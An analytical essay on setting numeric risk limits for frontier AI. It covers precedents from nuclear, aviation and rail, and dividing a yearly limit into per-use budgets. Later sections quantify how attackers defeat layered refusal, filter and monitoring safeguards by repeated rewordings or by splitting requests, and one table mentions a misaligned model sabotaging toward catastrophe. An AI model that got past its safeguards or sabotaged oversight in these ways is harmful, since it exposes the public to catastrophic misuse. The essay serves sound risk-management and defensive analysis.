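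*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers still choose a level of risk whenever they decide that their safeguards are good enough, but they don't state it and outsiders can't work it out. Campos and colleagues would prefer an explicit statement, such as a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They offer this only as sample wording, but a 10 percent chance each year amounts to a 65 percent chance of at least one such attack within ten years.

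### Copying other industries

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly set a tolerable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many use the same figure of 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual.

Limits for large accidents vary far more. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey from Sandia National Laboratories, in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The two ends of the range come from these rules:

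| Rule | Unacceptable level, per year | Acceptable level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The quoted range comes only from the last column. The middle column is closer to what HSE means by the limit of tolerability, and its figures are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. The gap is a factor of 100,000 in both columns. Some of the gap may be due to what each rule covers, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry. Even so, anyone who wants to copy a number for AI will find precedents that differ widely.

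The precedents also cover accidents far smaller than those that worry AI researchers most. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site, extended with a slope of −1, would permit an accident that kills all 8 billion people once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch nuclear rule, under which the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, would permit it once in about 6 × 10²² years. Regulators set these limits for single sites, and no estimate could be precise enough to apply them at this scale.

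People also copy numbers without saying what they apply to. Campos and colleagues describe aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but that limit applies only to a single failure condition.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed list of possible risk limits for AI. Its proposal would require developers to show a regulator that they keep each kind of risk below its limit.

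| Outcome caused by AI | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks or other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 each |
| Widespread loss of human control, possibly including extinction | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large increase in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misinformation that threatens national security or democracy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |
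| Unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

Wasil and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrations, and they do not derive them. They also do not state the time period the probabilities cover. If 1 in 100,000 is a yearly limit for each developer, ten developers operating exactly at that limit for a century would together create about a 1 percent chance of losing control.

Another option is to copy the French railway rule and require each new model to be at least as safe as what came before. Many developers already do something like this by estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that the baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If every model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk grows tenfold in about 24 releases, though no single increase looks alarming.

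AI regulators could adopt the nuclear industry's safety practices without adopting its numeric targets. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning. Nuclear regulators required these long before they calculated any probabilities.

### A small fraction of everyday risk

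The American nuclear goals limit a reactor's contribution to 0.1 percent of the risks its neighbours already face. People often misread this as a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal accident. Wasil and colleagues' paper is easy to misread in the same way, because its main text says that plants must keep the risk of deaths from accidents below 0.1 percent, and the correct meaning appears only in a footnote. The actual limit for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million a year, which is 2,000 times stricter than the misreading. Someone who allowed AI a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, believing that nuclear regulators do the same, would be accepting a chance of almost 10 percent per century.

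Wasil and colleagues cite the nuclear rule as a precedent but don't calculate a limit for AI from it. The calculation is simple for extinction, because each person's risk equals the chance that it happens. The table applies four existing limits on individual risk to extinction alone.

| Source of the limit | Highest chance of extinction per year | Chance per century | Average deaths per year among 8 billion people |
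|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent | 800,000 |
| German railway rule | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent | 80,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 0.01 percent | 8,000 |
| NRC's objective for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million | 0.005 percent | 4,000 |

A limit on individual risk treats 8 billion deaths on one day the same as 8 billion deaths spread over thousands of years. For example, a 1 percent chance of extinction per century adds no more to anyone's risk of death than road traffic does, but few people would call it tolerable. A limit on individual risk therefore works only as an upper bound, and a society that cares about its own survival needs a stricter limit.

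One could instead compare the risk from AI with the natural risk of extinction from events such as asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years. By the rule of three, this suggests that the natural risk is below 1 in 100,000 a year, and 0.1 percent of that limit is 1 in 100 million a year. The record is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be around to count the years if humanity had died out.

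### What the public tolerates

Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from past behaviour works only if people knew about the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. A post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views after he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". People who used chatbots before that week without knowing about the risk can't have been accepting it.

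Asking people directly avoids this problem, but surveys usually ask what people expect and not what they would accept. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults online on 14 April 2023. Its questions covered

- whether to pause some AI research,
- whether the government should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines,
- how much people worry about AI in daily life,
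- how likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 and within 50 years, and
- whether AI will do more good or harm.

It estimated that 70 percent of adults wanted regulation like the FDA's and 21 percent didn't. About 72 percent worried little or not at all in everyday life, and 66 percent thought extinction from AI "not at all likely".

None of these answers implies a limit on acceptable risk. Respondents can think extinction is impossible without saying what chance of it they would accept, or want an agency like the FDA without saying how strict it should be. To measure tolerance, a survey would have to specify an outcome, a period and the benefits, then vary the probability until respondents refused the risk. The difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million means little to most people, so the answers might depend heavily on how the question presented the numbers. A poll from 2023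 is also a poor guide to opinion after the panic of 2026.

### Weighing benefits against harms

Koessler and colleagues think a systematic comparison of costs and benefits may be necessary, because AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. Few regulators have attempted one. Shipping regulators did so by estimating aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships.

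Applied to AI with invented round numbers, the method works like this. Suppose that airlines earn $1 trillion a year and 250 people die, or one death for every $4 billion. An AI industry that earns $400 billion may then cause 100 deaths a year on average. If the only possible accident kills all 8 billion people, the limit is

100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ a year,

or 1 in 80 million. The weakness, as Koessler and colleagues note, is that revenue misses many of the benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

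The limit can also be set by counting lives instead of revenue. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, it would save 6 million lives a year, and an extinction risk of 1 in 1,300 a year would kill the same number on average. This limit is 60,000 times looser than the one based on revenue.

The second calculation assumes that the choice is between this AI and none. Fischhoff and colleagues argued that accepting any risk means choosing it over some alternative. Here the alternative may be to build the same AI a year later and more safely. On the same count of lives, a year's delay would result in 6 million deaths, and it is justified if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out people who would never be born. Anyone who values future generations would want a much stricter limit.

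Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a risk limit should always consider benefits. HSE rules out risks above its upper limit whatever their benefits, but Koessler and colleagues say this rule applies when someone uses an existing limit. Ziosi and colleagues raise the harder objection that cost-benefit analysis copes badly with deep uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. They mention a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures to show which decisions hold up best, but it doesn't produce a tolerable probability.

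### Russell's limit for extinction

Whitworth (2025) interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

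The starting figure doesn't match nuclear practice. The American benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, is a thousand times looser, and even the strictest national limits on core damage are 1 in a million. India's limit of 1 in 10 million is for large releases of radioactive material. These limits also apply to a single reactor, and the world has more than 400. Russell has used a different figure elsewhere, with The New World quoting him as saying that we accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown.

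Russell then treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, without explaining the factor. Applying that factor to the American benchmark gives a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. But if a meltdown killed 1,000 people, which is more than most have, keeping the average number of deaths equal would require a factor of 8 million and a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year. Russell's errors partly cancel out, because his limit for meltdowns is too strict and his factor for extinction is arguably far too small.

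The conclusion that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous also depends on an estimate of the risk. Whitworth cites figures of 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai. Dividing these directly by Russell's limits gives ratios of 10 million or more. Whitworth's ratios fit a risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a century. The ratio is rough at best, because the executives' figures have no stated period and Amodei was speaking of catastrophic harm in general. Still, a risk of 0.1 percent a year would be a hundred times too high even under a limit of 1 in 100,000.

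### Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere

In a 2025 paper, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the project that built the first atomic bomb. Tegmark's precedent is the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Before the test, physicists had considered whether the explosion might set off a fusion reaction that burned the whole atmosphere.

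According to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds to be "slightly less" than one in three million. PC Gamer repeated the figure, which appears to be a misquotation. Historians usually quote Buck's article as giving Compton's limit as approximately three in one million (1 in 333,000), which is nine times higher.

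Either way, the number has little support. The physicists' technical report on the danger compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose, and contains no such probability. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* notes that Hans Bethe had calculated such a fire was almost certainly impossible. The limit was apparently one man's private judgment, which a magazine published 14 years after the test.

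Compton's limit was the most risk he would accept, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate of how much risk there is, and a company could calculate it carefully without committing itself to any limit. Compton was also deciding about a single event, but a limit of three in a million for each new AI model would add up to 3 in 10,000 after a hundred models.

### Catastrophes without precedent

A common objection to all these limits is that nobody can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 0.38 percent. Spread over 78 years, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000.

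Whether the disagreement matters depends on the limit. Under HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, AI would be intolerable if the experts are right and tolerable if the superforecasters are. Under any limit of 1 in 100,000 or stricter, it would be intolerable whichever group is right. That conclusion might not hold if the true risk were far below both groups' estimates, as sceptics who consider extinction by AI practically impossible believe.

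Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a margin of safety to allow for such errors. If an estimate might be ten times too low, a developer would have to aim for a tenth of the limit. Raman and colleagues would rather set limits that are "good, not perfect" than wait for better data. Koessler and colleagues would make the margin larger for irreversible harms. They add that an overcautious limit also has a drawback, because it blocks safe, useful systems. Because these estimates differ so much, the margin could matter more than the limit.

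Extinction is only one of the harms at issue. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence". Raman and colleagues count discrimination and damage to democratic institutions among the intolerable risks but don't say where the limits should be. These harms may build up gradually instead of occurring as accidents.

### Consent and authority

In his strongest complaint, Russell asks what right anyone has to risk humanity's extinction "without asking us". The usual reply is that people living near a reactor or under a flight path never gave individual consent either. Regulators compensate by protecting them more strictly than workers, as HSE does with its factor of ten, and by letting the public comment on the rules. People can also move away from a reactor, and the country that licenses it usually receives most of the electricity. With general-purpose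 AI, nobody could escape a global catastrophe by moving, and most of those at risk can't vote where the AI companies are based.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, because companies keep much of the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Campos and colleagues agree and want a democratic process. They say that until regulators act, companies should publish their own limits, consult the public, and justify any departure from what other industries accept. Raman and colleagues favour deliberation among many groups, and they tested their recommendations at two workshops. The participants, who came from universities, companies, civil society and government, could improve the recommendations but were not elected.

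A company that set itself a strict limit might also fall behind its competitors. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do so alone because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem with the choice of baseline. If each company may count its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, its own model always seems to add little, so all of them can behave recklessly. An industry-wide limit would prevent this, but a national regulator can impose one only on companies in its jurisdiction.

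## Dividing a societal risk limit into budgets per use

Once a society has chosen a yearly limit on the risk from general-purpose AI, it can divide that limit to find how much risk a single use may carry. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills a million people. Five developers share the limit, each splits its share among ten kinds of catastrophe, and people use the models a trillion times a year in total. The probability that a single use causes a given kind of catastrophe must then be at most 10⁻¹⁷, or 1 in 100 quadrillion.

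### From a yearly limit to a single use

Each developer gets a fifth of the limit, 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and a tenth of that, 2 × 10⁻⁶, for each kind of harm. If the developers also have equal shares of the trillion uses, each handles 2 × 10¹¹ a year:

2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 10⁻¹⁷ per use.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe from AI | 10⁻⁴ | Illustrative |
| Developers | 5 | Illustrative |
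| Kinds of harm | 10 | Illustrative |
| Division among developers and kinds of harm | Equal | Convention |
| Users | 1 billion | Sourced, rounded |
| Uses per person per day | 3 | Sourced, rounded down |

The number of developers cancels out as long as each one's share of the limit matches its share of the uses.

People sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users (UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), or about 3.6 messages per user per day. OpenAI has since passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026)). At three messages a day each, they would send about 1.1 trillion a year. Google's Gemini app also has over a billion users (Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The total for both is therefore probably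 at least two trillion messages a year, even without counting programs that call models directly, and the budget should be at least twice as strict.

The ten kinds of harm are a weaker input, like aviation's hundred catastrophic conditions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI. The largest catalogue they cite, the MIT AI Risk Repository, has many overlapping entries. Overlaps make the budget stricter than necessary because one accident counts against two shares, while a missing kind of harm makes it too loose.

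### A limit on deaths

Starting from a limit of 100 deaths a year gives a much larger budget:

100 ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per use.

The 10⁻¹⁰ limit is ten million times the 10⁻¹⁷ above, yet both allow an average of 100 deaths a year, because a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a million deaths also averages 100. A factor of a million comes from the difference in how many people each failure kills. The remaining factor of ten is there because 10⁻¹⁰ covers all kinds of harm together.

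The 10⁻¹⁰ budget is far easier to check than the 10⁻¹⁷ budget. By the rule of three, confirming 10⁻¹⁰ takes 30 billion uses without a death, or 11 days of worldwide use. Confirming 10⁻¹⁷ would take 300,000 years at the same rate. Even the first check works only if somebody notices each death and traces it to the AI. If a man dies after taking the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, his death certificate will probably list only the medicine.

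### Budgets that researchers have proposed

Published failure budgets for AI are far looser. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes that a company count failures per 1,000 requests, weight them by severity and compare the result with a budget. For uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it suggests a budget of 1 undetected failure per 1,000 requests (0.1 percent). A company with 120 weighted failures in 200,000 requests would have a rate of 0.6 per 1,000, or 60 percent of its budget, which the scheme labels "elevated".

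At a trillion uses a year, a rate of 0.1 percent would allow a billion undetected failures annually. That may be tolerable for wrong figures in loan applications, and the paper justifies the rate by citing banking and consumer-protection rules. The rate would satisfy a limit of 100 deaths a year only if no more than 1 in 10 million of these failures killed somebody.

Levy and Perl, whose braking example appeared earlier, instead split the budget among operating conditions. *CENTRY* (2026) splits an AI system's total into shares for datasets, hardware and models, and keeps updating its estimate of how much of each share has been used. This is hard to apply when a harm requires a combination of two of them, for example when a model behaves badly only because of an error in its data. *RADE* (2026) gives each class of failure its own budget and separates losses that an operator can price from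 severe harms. By default, it counts harm to people who never accepted the risk as severe.

Each of these budgets covers a single system or organisation, so somebody still has to set the total.

### Uses, releases or tokens

The same yearly limit converts to very different numbers depending on the unit of exposure. This table covers all kinds of catastrophe combined, so the figure per use is 10⁻¹⁶.

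| Unit | Number per year | Budget per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Model release | 100, assuming 20 per developer | 10⁻⁶ |
| User | 1 billion | 10⁻¹³ |
| Use | 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Token | 10¹⁷, assumed | 10⁻²¹ |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ a year, so 10¹⁷ a year is a plausible round number for the whole industry.

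All five rows allow the same total risk. The unit matters because it determines what a developer has to demonstrate, and what the developer can do to make the number look better. A good unit is one that brings a fresh chance of failure each time, as an hour of flight does for a part that wears out. For general-purpose AI this depends on the harm:

- Bad medical advice can occur in any conversation, so uses are a reasonable unit.
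- A dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training is present from its release, and more use only gives it more chances to show.
- Thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on any day that the developer stores them, so this risk grows with time.
- The risk of an attack depends mainly on how many people would attempt one.

Uses are a poor unit for catastrophes because most uses could never cause one. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80 percent of conversations. If only 1 use in a million could contribute to a catastrophe, there would be a million such uses a year, and each could have a budget of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁶. But a developer would have to recognise those uses in advance. Another problem with counting all uses is that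 additional requests for recipes lower the rate of dangerous failures per use without making anyone safer.

A budget per release avoids this problem but has others. If a developer bundles 20 small updates into two large ones, either each release is allowed ten times the risk to keep the yearly total the same, or the developer's yearly allowance falls by 90%. A model that a billion people use for two years also gets the same budget as one that its developer withdraws after a week. The budget of 10⁻⁶ per release is a far larger number than 10⁻¹⁷, but confirming it from experience would still take three million releases without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years at 100 releases a year.

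### More use, stricter budgets

If the yearly limit stays fixed, the budget per use shrinks as use grows. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in 2026. Under a fixed yearly limit, Google's budget per token would have shrunk by a factor of about 330 in two years.

The budget per user would have changed much less. The Gemini app gained 350 million users in the year before it passed a billion, which would have cut the budget per user by about a third. Token use grows faster than the number of users, partly because each person uses AI more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Software that calls the models directly also adds tokens. Rijo reports that this traffic at Google rose 40 percent in three months, to nearly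 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, it would almost quadruple in a year.

Under a fixed yearly limit, the budget per use shrinks as use grows, so a model could meet its budget one year and miss it the next without having changed. A regulator could also fix the budget per use, as aviation regulators do per flight hour, and let the total risk rise. At a fixed 10⁻¹⁶ per use, with use doubling every year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would grow from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 after ten years. Carmakers can argue that the benefits of driving grow along with the failures, but this argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that also kills people who never used the product.

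### When copies fail together

The division above holds whether or not uses fail independently, because the chance that at least one of a set of events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. In a year, a trillion uses with a budget of 10⁻¹⁷ each therefore have at most a 10⁻⁵ chance of causing that kind of catastrophe.

The true chance may be far below the bound.

| How a trillion uses depend on each other | Chance of at least one failure a year, at 10⁻¹⁷ per use |
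|---|---|
| No two can fail in the same year | Exactly 10⁻⁵ |
| They fail independently | Very slightly below 10⁻⁵ |
| Either all fail or none do | 10⁻¹⁷ |

If either all uses fail or none do, the developer could let the failure probability per use rise to 10⁻⁵ and still keep the chance of a catastrophe within the limit. The budget of 10⁻¹⁷ would then be a trillion times stricter than necessary.

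Real models fall somewhere in between, because every copy has the same weights but receives different inputs. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has a flaw that causes one death per billion uses, and that a model without the flaw causes none. The average risk is 10⁻¹¹ per use, or ten deaths per trillion uses.

If the uses failed independently, about ten people would die each year, and the chance of a year without a death would be 1 in 22,000. With the shared flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that about 1,000 people do. The average is ten deaths in both cases, because expected harms add up whether or not the failures are related. Correlation therefore justifies a looser budget only when the limit is on the chance of any failure, as it would be for extinction. A limit on the average number of deaths must still be divided among all the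 uses.

Clustering also matters under rules that penalise large accidents more heavily, such as the Dutch nuclear rule. But the 1,000 deaths in this example would be spread over a year and many countries. If a regulator treated them as 1,000 separate accidents, each would be too small for the Dutch rule to cover.

An advantage of a shared flaw is that people can find it early. The flawed model would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through its first three billion uses without a death. A developer that releases a model to a few users and watches closely could withdraw it before most of the 1,000 deaths occur. Early monitoring doesn't help if a later event triggers the flaw, or if the first failure is the catastrophe.

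### Budgets for the steps of a long task

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a task does serious damage, such as deleting a customer database, and the task takes 1,000 steps. Dividing that limit equally gives each step a budget of 1 in a million. An agent that made a damaging error once in 10,000 steps would do damage in about 9.5 percent of tasks if its errors were independent.

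Equal shares waste most of the budget, because many steps only read or draft something. If the company can undo mistakes in all but ten steps, each of those ten can have a budget of 1 in 10,000. The company can further reduce the number of steps that need a share by having a person approve certain actions, if that person actually checks them.

Testing steps one at a time can miss the most important errors. If the agent misunderstands its instructions in 1 task in 500 and every misunderstanding leads to damage, these errors alone cause twice the permitted damage, however well the agent performs each step. A test that starts each step from a correct history would never detect them.

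The number of steps also depends partly on how a step is defined. An agent that runs a script of 50 commands could be counted as taking one step or 50. Under a fixed budget per step, counting 50 steps allows 50 times as much risk for the same work. Railway engineers have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one function. If each of the trillion yearly uses set off a task of 1,000 steps, the catastrophe budget of 10⁻¹⁷ per use would become 10⁻²⁰ per step.

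### Refusal, filter and monitoring

Developers can protect against misuse with several safeguards in a row, and the arithmetic is that of layer of protection analysis. In this invented example, 1,000 people a year seriously try to get an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and 1 in 1,000 of those who get it goes on to cause a catastrophe. The industry's budget for this kind of harm is a tenth of the yearly limit, or 10⁻⁵. The share of attempts that may get through is

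10⁻⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 0.001) = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. Three safeguards stand in the way. The model fails to refuse 1 time in 100, a filter on its answers misses 1 in 100, and monitoring fails to close the account in time 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ of attempts succeed, which just meets the budget.

Suppose some attempts use a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, such as splitting the request into harmless-looking questions. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is the same in every row of this table.

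| Attempts with such a disguise | Attempts that get through | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² |

In the last row, the filter and the monitoring add no protection beyond the model's own refusals. A developer who measured each safeguard separately would get the same results for this row as for the first, although the risk in this row is a thousand times higher.

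Common causes are likely if the developer trains the filter on the same examples as the model, or uses a copy of the model as the filter. Monitoring based on different information, such as payment details or account history, is more likely to catch what the others miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that layering imperfect safeguards can give much stronger protection, which is true in every row but the last. How much stronger depends on the overlap. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler risk models often treat related factors as independent. A Bayesian network can represent the overlap because it records how each probability depends on the others, but experts find it hard to supply the well-calibrated numbers it needs.

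The required strength of the chain also depends on the model's abilities. If a more capable model raised the chance that successful attackers cause a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the safeguards could let through only 1 attempt in a million. Campos and colleagues generalise this by treating risk tolerance, capability and safeguards as three quantities, any two of which determine the third.

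### Attackers who search for the failing input

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that a system is likely to receive. For ordinary users, testers can estimate it from a sample and project it forward. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *n* queries is dangerous, meaning that its probability of producing a harmful answer exceeds a chosen threshold:

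1 − (share of queries below the threshold)ⁿ.

If 1 query in a million is above the threshold, a million queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and ten million will almost certainly include one. So small a share is hard to estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones, and its better method generally became more accurate with more test queries. Forecasting for a trillion queries from 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a billion.

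These forecasts require later queries to resemble the test queries, but attackers look for inputs that don't. Suppose a model gives dangerous help for 1 in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request. Someone who asks once has a 0.01 percent chance of success, but someone whose script tries 30,000 independent rewordings has a 95 percent chance. If that person then publishes the wording that worked, everyone who copies it succeeds nearly every time until the developer blocks it, even though the model hasn't changed.

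Getting a current model to comply with a harmful request may take much less searching. Levy and Perl cite a study in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. If 5 percent of rewordings turned a refusal into compliance, 59 independent tries would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 20 percent, 14 tries would be enough.

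Developers can make it harder to search for a rewording that causes a failure by limiting the number of attempts. If a model fails on 1 rewording in 10,000 and the developer closes each account after ten attempts, the chance of finding a failure with one account is 0.1 percent. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can make 10,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 percent.

Other industries mostly leave attackers out of their probabilities. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals, and Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate because, like aviation engineers, they treat failures as random. Doing the same for general-purpose AI would leave out some of the most serious harms. A regulator could instead limit successful attacks per year and require developers to show how many hours of skilled work it takes to defeat their safeguards. Somebody would still have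 to predict how many people will put in those hours, and that number can change suddenly. In the biological weapons example, if all 1,000 attackers learned the disguise that defeats every safeguard, the expected rate of catastrophes would rise from one in 100,000 years to one a year.

### Who would hold each share

A regulator or an international body would have to be responsible for the yearly total, because no single developer controls what the others do. Leaving it with the developers can make it unclear whose limit it is. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, but their sample limit of 10 percent a year refers to "an LLM". If five developers each treated this as their own limit, the chance of at least one attack on critical infrastructure would be 41 percent a year, assuming the developers' risks are independent. *Harmonizing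 AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that companies adopt common thresholds, which would make their limits comparable but would not by itself cap their combined risk.

| Share | Possible holder | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | Regulator or international body | No such body covers every developer |
| One developer's share | The company's board | Equal shares or shares by usage |
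| One kind of harm | A named manager in the company | The list of harms is incomplete |
| One use or task | The business that builds a product on the model | It doesn't control the model |

Dividing the total equally among developers would give the largest developer the strictest budget per use. If one company handled 80 percent of the trillion uses and four others handled 5 percent each, the large company's budget for each kind of harm would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per use, and its competitors' would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is 16 times looser. Dividing the total by usage would give everyone 10⁻¹⁷ per use, but would also reward companies for growing. Either way, a new developer can enter only if the others give up part of their shares or the regulator has kept a reserve.

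Campos and colleagues would give each risk within a company a "risk owner", one person responsible for managing it. Responsibility is less clear between companies. If a hospital builds an appointment system on another company's model, the hospital decides what the system may do and the developer decides what the model refuses. Ziosi and colleagues note that some companies are both developers and providers, that others modify existing models and reuse them in new fields, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. A failure caused by the interaction between the hospital's software and the developer's model could then fall outside both budgets.

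Anyone who holds a share of the risk limit has an interest in making that share bigger. *RADE* observes that looser budgets and lower estimates of loss both make more products look acceptable to their operator. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model.

A product can meet its overall risk budget while dividing the risk unfairly among its users. Suppose that a medical chatbot has a budget of 1 harmful answer in 1,000. For the 95 percent of its users who write in English, 1 answer in 2,000 is harmful, but for the rest, about 1 in 95 is. The average meets the budget, but the second group bears about 21 times the risk. *RADE* warns of this problem and notes that language models already perform worse for some languages and social groups. Separate budgets for each group would prevent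 it, though smaller groups provide less evidence of whether the product meets their budgets.

No one can enforce a risk budget per use once a developer has published a model's weights. People can run copies on their own computers, remove the safeguards and use the model as often as they like, and the developer cannot count those uses or withdraw the copies. The developer would instead have to meet a budget per release before publishing the weights, based on an estimate of everything that anyone might later do with the model.

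## What AI developers and regulators use in place of a derived target

As of the end of 2026, neither the leading AI developers' safety frameworks nor the main laws on advanced AI set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model at which its developer promises stronger safeguards. Carmakers similarly use a fault's class to decide how strictly to develop a function, but the stricter classes also come with a maximum failure rate.

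### Capability thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of risk, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

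| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
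| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing pathways to severe harm |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks (2025 wording) | Help enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

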